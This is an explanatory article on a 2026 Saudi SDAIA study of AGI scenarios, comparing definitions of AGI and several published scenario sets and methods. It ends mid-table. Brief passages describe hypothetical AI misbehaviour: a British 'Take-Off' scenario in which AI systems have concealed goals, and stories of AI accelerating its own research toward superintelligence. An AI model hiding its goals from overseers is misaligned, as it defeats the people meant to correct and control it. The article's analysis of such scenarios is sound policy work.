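# The SDAIA study of July 2026 on how artificial general intelligence could develop

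## SDAIA, artificial general intelligence and the Geneva meeting of July 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the great majority of cognitive tasks. On 8 July 2026 the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported on a set of scenarios for how AGI could develop, from a study by the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body responsible for data and AI in Saudi Arabia. SDAIA may have finished the study some time before. The article also reported a call by Saudi officials, made around a United Nations meeting in Geneva that week, for international partnership to close gaps in AI.

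### The authority behind the study

King Salman created SDAIA by royal decree on 30 August 2019. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) describes it as an independent government entity, based in Riyadh, that is linked directly to the prime minister and has sole responsibility for national data. SDAIA safeguards that data, provides cloud services and develops the national strategies for data and AI. DGA Group's consultancy overview, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), ranks it as the kingdom's most important regulator of data and AI. SDAIA therefore promotes AI, supplies some of the infrastructure and regulates the technology, which is relevant context for its published views on where AI is going.

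The stated reasons for founding SDAIA were mostly economic. Vision 2030, the Saudi reform programme, aims to make the economy less dependent on oil, and Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Spearheads Saudi Arabia's AI Transformation and Ethical Innovation* describes data as an economic resource that SDAIA is supposed to use to increase innovation and national competitiveness. The first board suggests that security mattered too. According to Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management*, four of its eight members were the ministers of finance, of trade and investment, of economy and planning, and of communications. The other four were the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of general intelligence and the head of state security.

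Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. When SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) came out, he was deputy prime minister and the king was prime minister. He has since become prime minister, so he is now both SDAIA's chairman and the prime minister it answers to. SDAIA's president in 2025 was Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Sheffield. He held the rank of minister, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*.

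SDAIA's legal remit includes studies of the future. Its statute requires it to provide foresight capabilities as well as the governance of data and AI, according to a summary in the Saudi daily Okaz. Its publications so far have mostly been surveys of a technology and its policy setting. SDAIA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman wrote "Innovation Oasis", which examines the kingdom's strategy for generative AI and the possible pitfalls, according to Oliver Wyman's *How KSA Is Using Generative AI To Transform Its Economy*. Another SDAIA report covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use outside software with little supervision. According to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI*, the report traces the idea from the rule-based systems of the 1950s, lists six core capabilities and sets out a roadmap for adoption across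 sectors.

SDAIA's 2026 study is easy to confuse with its earlier one, "Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence", which dates from 2025 at the latest and deals mainly with regulation. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence* summarises the earlier study's main finding, which is that countries take varied approaches to AI and specific frameworks for regulating AGI do not yet exist. It defines AGI loosely, as a level of AI expected to perform tasks similarly to humans. The definition does not specify which tasks or which humans, though both greatly affect what counts as AGI.

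### What counts as AGI

Most competing definitions start from the same idea but measure different things. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 background note from a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gives the common version, which is a so far hypothetical system at least as able as people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". This definition measures the breadth of a system's abilities, leaving out physical work and whether anybody would pay for the tasks.

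OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in terms of economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is higher in two respects, since the system has to work largely on its own and has to beat people rather than equal them. It may be lower in another, because many mental tasks that people can do have no market price.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale that treats AGI as a matter of degree. It runs from "Emerging", where a system matches unskilled humans in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", where it outperforms all skilled humans. The researchers placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level because they had some ability in a broad range of fields but remained below the median skilled person in most.

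A few definitions are based on AI's effects rather than its capabilities. METR mentions $100 billion in profits, a threshold Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on, and 10% growth in world GDP. METR itself uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months.

The importance of the choice became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same threshold, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and compares the model with the tests that researchers have proposed.

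Astra's results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment and infer the goal without written instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored much lower on operating software than on mathematics, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

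By DeepMind's levels, "Emerging" AGI already existed in 2023 and Astra is a further advance. By the common definition, the case is arguable. Someone who thinks that mathematics and learning in new environments are representative of cognitive tasks will be inclined to agree with Huang, though the AutomationBench results count against his view. OpenAI's charter is harder to satisfy, because a system that fails at a large share of practical computer tasks has not obviously outperformed humans at most valuable work. A benchmark score cannot meet the economic thresholds, which require profits or growth that would take time to appear even if the model could produce them.

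AGI Society concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a near-perfect score on its benchmark as proof of AGI. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have suggested ten very different tasks and would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these criteria when he answered Huang.

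Around the time of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society treats this as relevant evidence about what OpenAI is developing, but not as an ability that Astra has shown. That distinction seems right, because saying that one system can do most of what humans do is a stronger claim than saying that AI systems can collectively.

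Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. METR describes it as AI more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans, a standard it takes from the top of DeepMind's ladder. SDAIA's earlier study instead sorts AI into narrow, general and super classes, which suggests that general intelligence arrives first and superintelligence follows. Astra fits that sequence poorly because it is close to the ceiling in one kind of mathematics but well short of it in routine automation.

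### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or by when, with a probability or a range. According to Riyadh Daily, SDAIA's earlier study includes forecasts from some experts who expect AGI by 2030 and others who expect it between 2040 and 2060. Such forecasts can be shown to be wrong only if people agree on what counts as AGI. Anyone who shares Brockman's view would say that AGI arrived four years before 2030, while a reader who requires 10% economic growth would say that it has not arrived yet.

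A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, which its writers don't claim is the most likely. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers who have to make decisions under "deep uncertainty", where nobody can give probabilities that others would accept. In the "Plateau" scenario, as described in the Centre for Future Generations' online edition, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications without becoming general.

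Suppose a government is about to spend heavily on data centres. A forecaster might tell it that progress has a 20% chance of stalling by 2030 (an invented figure), and would deserve blame if such estimates were regularly wrong. "Plateau" describes a stall in detail without estimating its probability, so that the government can consider whether the data centres would still be worth having if progress stalled.

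Scenarios can still be criticized. "Plateau" describes the models of 2026 as still struggling with basic reasoning tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's results, although progress could stall later and for other reasons. Scenarios become less plausible gradually, and a set of them can also fail by leaving out what actually happens. But it would be a mistake to read SDAIA's scenarios as a Saudi prediction of when AGI will arrive, or to add them up as though they were equally likely.

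### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Geneva meeting was the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum on rules for AI. In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the forum as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the Palexpo convention centre. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, co-chaired it. The International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) AI for Good Global Summit ran alongside it from 7 to 10 July.

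Reuters called the event the "first-ever government-level global dialogue on AI", in a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat as *UN Chief Warns AI is Developing Faster than Rules Can Keep Up* (2026). This slightly overstates its novelty, since governments had been holding AI summits since 2023, when they met at Bletchley Park in Britain. The ITU claims more narrowly that it is the first platform under a General Assembly mandate where member states and other interested parties meet on AI governance. The main difference from earlier summits, which were by invitation, is that every UN member has a seat. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

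The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot pass rules that bind states or companies. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* describes its task as facilitating open, transparent and inclusive exchanges on subjects including trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source development and the compatibility of different countries' rules. One of the four themes in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, was the AI divide, meaning the differences between countries in access to computing capacity, data and skills and in their say over the rules. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days. Its first session produced a summary by the co-chairs that records the main discussions and "emerging areas of convergence".

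António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened by telling delegates that AI was spreading faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. He urged globally harmonised rules, a demand that goes well beyond the Dialogue's powers. At best, the Dialogue can help prepare for such rules by showing where governments already agree. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, and on 16 October 2026 the United Nations appointed new co-chairs for that meeting, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea.

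A forum without binding powers is still useful to a government that wants to be heard on AI, because nearly everyone attends and announcing a position is easy. Saudi Arabia announced on 5 July that it would take part, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI governance dialogue* (2026). In Geneva, it then called for global partnership, and the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) published the call on its website as *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps*. SDAIA was also due to appear on 8 July, the day of the newspaper report on its AGI study, in a 45-minute session at Palexpo with Prince Sultan University and other Saudi bodies. ITU's *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) announced the session as a presentation of the kingdom as an emerging global hub for AI.

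## The scenarios in the SDAIA study

It is unclear how many scenarios the SDAIA study contains, what they assume about the technology, whether SDAIA attached dates or probabilities to them, and what policies it recommended. A limited search found neither the study nor a Saudi Press Agency account of it. The headline and summary of Asharq Al-Awsat's *دعوة سعودية للشراكة الدولية لسد الفجوات* (2026) don't describe the scenarios, though the full article may.

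The headline describes what the study does with the scenarios using the verb *tarsud*, "observes" or "tracks", which would fit a survey of scenarios written by others. SDAIA's earlier reports on agentic AI and on AGI governance were also largely surveys. But Arabic headlines use this verb for all kinds of research, so SDAIA may well have built the scenarios itself. A survey would mostly show which outside work SDAIA takes seriously, while original scenarios would show what SDAIA thinks could happen.

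The newspaper's headline pairs the study with the Saudi call for partnership, and the summary is entirely about the kingdom's part in the Geneva dialogue. The newspaper covered the two together, but that doesn't establish that SDAIA wrote the study for the meeting.

### The 2025 study on governance

The press coverage of SDAIA's earlier study is more informative. That study, subtitled "Current Landscape and Future Prospects", covers AGI's regulation and its possible effects on development, the economy and healthcare. The accounts in Riyadh Daily and in Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Study Highlights the Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* are so similar that both are probably based on the same SDAIA announcement, in which case they don't independently confirm each other.

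According to both outlets, SDAIA argues that AGI could bring large gains in automation, economic growth and scientific discovery if countries adopt the right strategies, but that it may advance faster than the rules for it. SDAIA therefore wants countries to coordinate their regulation. Neither outlet explains what the coordinated rules would require of AI developers or who would enforce them.

In Leaders MENA's account, AGI means AI that can perform intellectual tasks at a human level, so a system would not need to do physical work to qualify. Riyadh Daily's wording is looser and could be read as requiring physical work too.

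The outlets also differ on the expert forecasts. Riyadh Daily gives dates for AGI itself, whereas Leaders MENA says the first group of experts expects "progress" by 2030 and the second expects "advancements" between 2040 and 2060. Hardly anyone would dispute the Leaders MENA version. Riyadh Daily's is probably closer to what SDAIA meant, since both outlets introduce the dates as predictions of when AGI will be realised. Neither outlet names the experts or says how many are in each group, so the dates don't show which view most of them hold.

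Governments had about five years from 2025 to write the AGI rules that SDAIA found missing if the first group is right, and at least fifteen if the second group is. A scenario study could examine both cases, but neither account mentions SDAIA doing so in 2025.

SDAIA cited Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States, as a sign of growing commitment to AGI. Riyadh Daily describes about $500 billion as "allocated for AGI development", while Leaders MENA presents the figure as an estimate of the project's size. The second wording is safer because OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 only that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, and the data centres can also run ordinary AI products.

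Both accounts end with favourable remarks about Saudi Arabia. Riyadh Daily mentions advanced digital infrastructure and regulatory frameworks that are still being developed. Leaders MENA describes the frameworks as "leadership in crafting policies". SDAIA supplies some of the infrastructure and regulates AI in the kingdom, so it is assessing its own work.

Another Saudi body, the Research, Development and Innovation Authority, aims to develop a national AGI by 2050. Its acting head, Mohammed Alotaibi, presented the goal at the LEAP technology conference in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*. The authority's two other "moonshot" deadlines are 2040 for five "cognitive cities" and 2045 for a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The 2050 date falls in the middle of the later range in SDAIA's study, but it is a goal for Saudi Arabia's own system, not a forecast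 of when AGI will first exist.

### Whether the 2026 study is new

The 2026 study is probably new work. Neither account of the 2025 study mentions scenarios, and that study was mainly about governing AGI, while the 2026 headline is about how AGI develops. The 2026 study could still be a sequel, or the same material presented again, since a study with "future prospects" in its title might have contained scenarios that the press left out. SDAIA also had an occasion to publicise older work in July 2026, when, according to Okaz, its president was discussing AI governance with international officials on the sidelines of the Geneva dialogue.

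## How AGI scenarios are constructed, and how other sets compare

It is unclear how SDAIA built its scenarios, but several governments and research groups have explained how they built theirs. The most systematic use general morphological analysis, in which analysts list every combination of answers to a few open questions and discard the contradictory ones. Others vary only the speed of progress, or write a single detailed story.

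### The method step by step

Analysts start by choosing key uncertainties, which are open questions whose answers would greatly change the outcome. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a set of projections for European decision-makers last updated in August 2026, does not include data centre construction among its key uncertainties. The institute thinks construction matters a great deal but treats it as a background condition that is the same in every projection.

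The questions should also overlap as little as possible. The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind the "Plateau" scenario, started with 25 candidate factors and kept nine. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how well AI systems can work on their own, which another factor already partly covered.

The next step is to give each question a few possible answers. Suppose a planner asks four questions about AI in 2035 and allows three answers to each (the example is invented):

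| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast do capabilities improve? | They stall | They continue at the recent pace | They accelerate |
| How much AI research does AI do? | Little | About half | Nearly all |
| Who leads? | One developer | A few companies | Many, including makers of open models |
| What international rules exist? | None | Voluntary standards | A binding treaty |

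A combination takes one answer from each row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Larger tables quickly become unmanageable. *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a table with seven questions and six answers to each, which produces 279,936 combinations.

There are too many combinations to read through, so analysts check pairs of answers instead. Seven questions with six answers each give only 756 pairs, and ruling out one impossible pair removes every combination that includes it. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, adds that this check tests whether the concepts are clear. Two analysts who disagree about whether a pair is possible may mean different things by a term such as "stall".

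In the example, the planner might first rule out stalled capabilities together with AI doing nearly all AI research, reasoning that so much automated research would surely produce some progress. That pair answers two of the four questions. The other two can still be answered in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, so ruling out the pair removes nine of the 81 combinations and leaves 72.

The planner might then rule out accelerating capabilities together with AI doing little of the research, which removes another nine combinations. Capabilities can't stall and accelerate at once, so no combination contains both forbidden pairs, and 63 remain. If the second forbidden pair had instead been a single leading developer and a binding treaty, one combination would have contained both pairs, and 64 would have remained.

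Both exclusions are debatable. AI could do nearly all the research and still make no progress if there were too few chips to run the experiments, and human researchers could make a breakthrough without much help from AI. Analysts can safely exclude a pair that is logically contradictory, but most of the pairs they exclude are only implausible, and what seems implausible depends on their beliefs about AI.

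The planner now has to choose a handful of scenarios that differ in useful ways. There are just over seven million ways to choose five combinations out of 63, and no calculation can identify the best five, because which differences are useful depends on who will use the scenarios. A labour ministry would probably want them to differ in how much work AI can do. A foreign ministry might care more about who leads and the terms of the treaties.

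The planner then writes a narrative for each scenario, explaining how the world gets from the present to that combination of answers, often year by year. This can expose problems that the check missed, since three answers may be inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent. Finally, the planner attaches signposts, which are observable events or measurements that would show which scenario is coming true. In the example, a year in which new models scored no better than old ones would suggest a stall.

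### Judgement in real scenario sets

The British government has built real scenarios in much the same way as this example. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that its first set, made in 2023, used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. A different panel could have chosen a different five from the same 13.

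For the June 2026 update, the office separated the effect on jobs from the adoption of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and rewrote all five scenarios. It also added a scenario with entirely new themes, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The aim is sensible, but it was the office's editorial choice and could not have come from the analysis.

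The Centre for Future Generations turned its nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers. It then excluded the quarter of them in which the United States and China race for AI dominance but AI hasn't greatly sped up AI research. It reasoned that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without rapidly compounding research gains. That is plausible, although governments have raced for technologies with less to gain.

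The centre also excluded cases that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every rival, with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. These conditions seem to contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would meet both. Read literally, the rule therefore also excludes the futures in which China is clearly winning.

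The centre dropped some combinations for reasons other than inconsistency. It left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says this outcome is not unlikely, but that cases of misuse are more relevant to policymakers. A reader who saw only the finished scenarios might wrongly conclude that the centre expected open models to lead to disaster.

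The centre's first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some of the 20 outside experts who reviewed it thought a long standoff was just as possible, so the published scenario has both endings. The centre also added a more decentralised ending to its fastest scenario after Chinese companies released competitive open models.

### What the sets contain

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, its five finished scenarios differ mainly in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid gains or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents that still need human oversight. In one ending, tireless digital workers produce growth while labour loses out, and in the other, a handful of firms become too powerful for governments to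 challenge.

The remaining three scenarios assume faster progress. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs, and the scenario can end in either licensed development or an unstable pause. "Arms Race" includes a state-backed training run. "Takeoff" leads to artificial superintelligence. The centre gave each scenario a growth rate for the computing used in the largest training run, from 2.5 times a year in "Plateau" to 3.5 times in "Takeoff", and growth slows over time in all of them.

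The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a simpler set of scenarios in the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios differ only in the speed of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They draw on expert interviews, a literature review and extrapolations of past trends.

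The study gives a historical example for each speed of progress. The example for a stall is passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. For a slowdown, it is the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the easy ones. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips, is the example for continued progress, and the falling cost of DNA sequencing is the example for acceleration.

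Hobbs and colleagues also rate AI in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 4 by 2030 on the two abilities that involve robots or handling objects, and 5 on the other seven. AGI appears only as a variant of this scenario, in which AI also matches humans at physical work. This definition of AGI is more demanding than the common one, which leaves out physical work.

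A second set of numbers gives the length of the software tasks that AI can finish at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. By mid-2030 this length is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. These figures assume that the length settles at double its 2025 level in a stall, that each doubling takes 30% longer than the last in a slowdown, and that each is 10% quicker than the last under acceleration.

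In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues thank the Saudi delegation, among others, for its input. Saudi officials therefore knew of at least one set of AI scenarios before July 2026, though Hobbs and colleagues don't say whether SDAIA was involved.

The appliedAI Institute also separates its projections by speed alone, but assigns them probabilities. For the 36 months from 2026 to 2029, it gives a 5% chance to a plateau, 50% to continued progress at the recent pace and 45% to accelerated progress. These add up to 100% because the institute defines the three projections as mutually exclusive and covering every possibility. The British scenarios couldn't have such probabilities without a redesign, since the future may mix elements of several of them.

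The institute uses the probabilities to sort 33 policy measures. Twenty are "no regret", meaning worth doing at any speed of progress, such as AI training for public administrators. Eight more are worthwhile unless progress levels off, which the institute gives a 5% chance. The last five, including emergency fiscal measures, are only for accelerated progress. In practice, the second group barely differs from the first, because few governments would hold back a useful measure over such a small chance of not needing it.

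The British set has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. In "Slow Burn", businesses give AI limited autonomy and job losses stay concentrated in junior roles. In "Open Frontier", the technology is similar, but cheap open models spread widely, and so does misuse. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, and the two scenarios differ mainly in whether people stay involved in the work.

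In the fifth British scenario, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. It is also the scenario in which AI systems have concealed goals and developers neglect safety in a race with China. A ministry that uses the set can't easily separate the effects of fast progress from those of poor safety, since no scenario has the first without the second. The set is also unusual in having no scenario where progress truly stalls, because even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

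Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a single story in *AI 2027*, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its own research until it becomes superintelligent. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story has a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which they added later.

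The table compares the five sets.

| Set | Method | Horizon | Number of scenarios | Probabilities | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no factors, consistency checks, expert review | 2029 to 2032, depending on the ending | 5, with 10 endings | None | Policymakers |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One story written period by period, with tabletop exercises | Mainly 2025 to 2027 | 1, with 2 endings | None on the endings; separate forecasts of dates | The general public and AI specialists |
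| appliedAI Institute | Speed of progress only, tracked with signals | 36 months, to 2029 | 3 | 5%, 50% and 45% | European decision-makers |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress only, with interviews and trend extrapolation | 2030 | 4, with 8 variants | None | Governments |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties on five-point scales, workshops, expert review | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 5 | None | British policymakers |

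All the sets except *AI 2027* treat both slow and very fast progress as plausible, but their agreement is not fully independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, as were Hobbs and Docherty. The centre also took its upper limits on computing partly from *AI 2027*. Several of the sets rely on the same METR measurements of task length.

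### What scenarios do for planning

Governments mostly use scenarios to stress-test policies, by asking how a policy would perform in each future. For example, a labour ministry might plan to retrain 50,000 office workers a year. That might be enough in "Slow Burn" but would be far too few in "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces a large share of all cognitive workers by 2030. Even without knowing which future is coming, the ministry can see that it should design a programme that can expand quickly.

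A scenario can be used to test a policy only if it doesn't already include that policy. The Government Office for Science therefore left any action by the British government out of its scenarios. This makes them gloomier than they would otherwise be, so they shouldn't be read as what Britain should expect.

The office reports that departments have used its first set widely and that demand is regular. This is some evidence that officials find scenarios helpful, though it comes from the body that makes them. It doesn't show that the plans got better, which would be hard to establish because nobody can observe how the same ministry would have decided without the scenarios.

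Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The office made its first set in 2023 and published it in 2025, after AI had changed a great deal. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that one or two months of AI development can substantially change how AI is expected to progress, and it stopped adding new content three months before publication.

### Stories mistaken for predictions

A common objection to scenarios is that people mistake a vivid story for a prediction. Adding detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent developments that each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who finds each step reasonable can easily conclude that the whole story is probable.

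The reception of *AI 2027* supports this objection. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says in its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror all implied the group had been confident of a milestone such as AGI in 2027. Some newspapers also compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a middle estimate from a new one, which made the change look larger than it was.

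The most likely year for AGI and the median estimate can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which the total chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. For *AI 2027*, the most likely year was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

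The newspapers were careless, but Kokotajlo and colleagues deserve part of the blame. They put a year in the title, called the story their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They did not add a prominent note about the median dates until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

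*AI 2027* is weak evidence against scenarios in general, because it was meant partly as a forecast. Readers are less likely to mistake a set of five contrasting futures for a prediction, since the five can't all come true. However, they may still focus on the most dramatic one.

Concrete detail also has benefits. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that specific claims let people check later who was right. Their group, the AI Futures Project, checked its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story predicted that scores would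 rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because the group had by then removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too optimistic. The story had also predicted that China's government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this and listed it as a clear miss.

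The group's forecasts moved later, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

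The forecast timelines shortened slightly again in August, but the forecasters now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. They had not previously agreed on whether to assume this, so the earlier and later dates are only roughly comparable.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal, not a prediction. Readers who take it as a prediction, as they would *AI 2027*, will wrongly conclude that the group expects the future it describes.

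### Whether a set without probabilities can be wrong

Critics can also object that a set of scenarios without probabilities is impossible to refute. The OECD described both a stall and an acceleration in progress, so either outcome would fit its set. An institution can therefore publish such a set without risking its reputation.

The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work and presents scenarios as a tool for dealing with deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. This reasoning has some merit, since officials who hear that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop reading.

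But many decisions depend on likelihoods. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion, but only if progress accelerates. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. A government needs some estimate to decide, and without a public one, its officials will use a private guess that nobody else can examine. If probabilities are public, people can at least argue about whether 45% is too high.

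Planners can partly solve this problem by working backwards from the decision. They then need to judge only whether the chance of acceleration is above or below 10%, which is much easier than agreeing on a number. They don't need probabilities for measures that are useful in every scenario. The difficulty remains for expensive measures that help in only one future and whose break-even probability is close to people's own estimates.

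These sets can also be proved wrong if they contain numbers. The OECD's stall scenario has AI finishing 4-hour software tasks in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's measurements had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but it didn't stall where Hobbs and colleagues supposed it might. Their evidence ended in October 2025, so the figure was out of date within about four months.

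A set of scenarios with probabilities is harder to test than one might expect. If AI progress did level off by 2029, the appliedAI Institute could fairly reply that things with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, and the institute will have only one outcome for this 36-month period. That outcome can't settle whether 50% and 45% were the right probabilities for the other two projections.

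The institute's signposts can be checked much sooner. It expected scores below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, if progress levelled off. It now lists a best score of 84.6%, so the plateau scenario is already wrong on that measure. For SWE-bench Verified, it associates scores near 90% with continued progress and scores above 95% with acceleration. But its page, dated 6 August 2026, still lists 79.2%, from early 2026, as the best score, although Anthropic had released newer models by then. AI tools collect the institute's signals and human experts review them, but an outdated score can still make progress look slower than it is.

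## The technical causes that separate fast, slow and stalled progress

The scenario sets differ mainly in how fast AI improves. That speed depends on how much AI systems help build better ones, and on how soon developers run short of chips, power, data, money or time. Researchers at Google DeepMind have examined both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

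The SDAIA study defines AGI as roughly the level of the median person but sets a far higher bar for superintelligence. A superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Progress could therefore stall after AGI but far short of superintelligence.

The routes can run in parallel. If larger models stopped improving, developers would probably put more effort into new paradigms, so one route failing would not by itself stall progress. In the essay *What comes after AGI?*, published on 19 November, Genewein (2026) keeps the same four routes and treats the period beyond AGI as a subject for empirical research.

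### The growth of effective compute

All four routes benefit from effective compute, which is computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates. Better hardware has increased the computation that a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for a decade. Better algorithms contribute another factor of about 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at these rates if some of this growth stopped.

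| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | × 11.25 | 2.9 |
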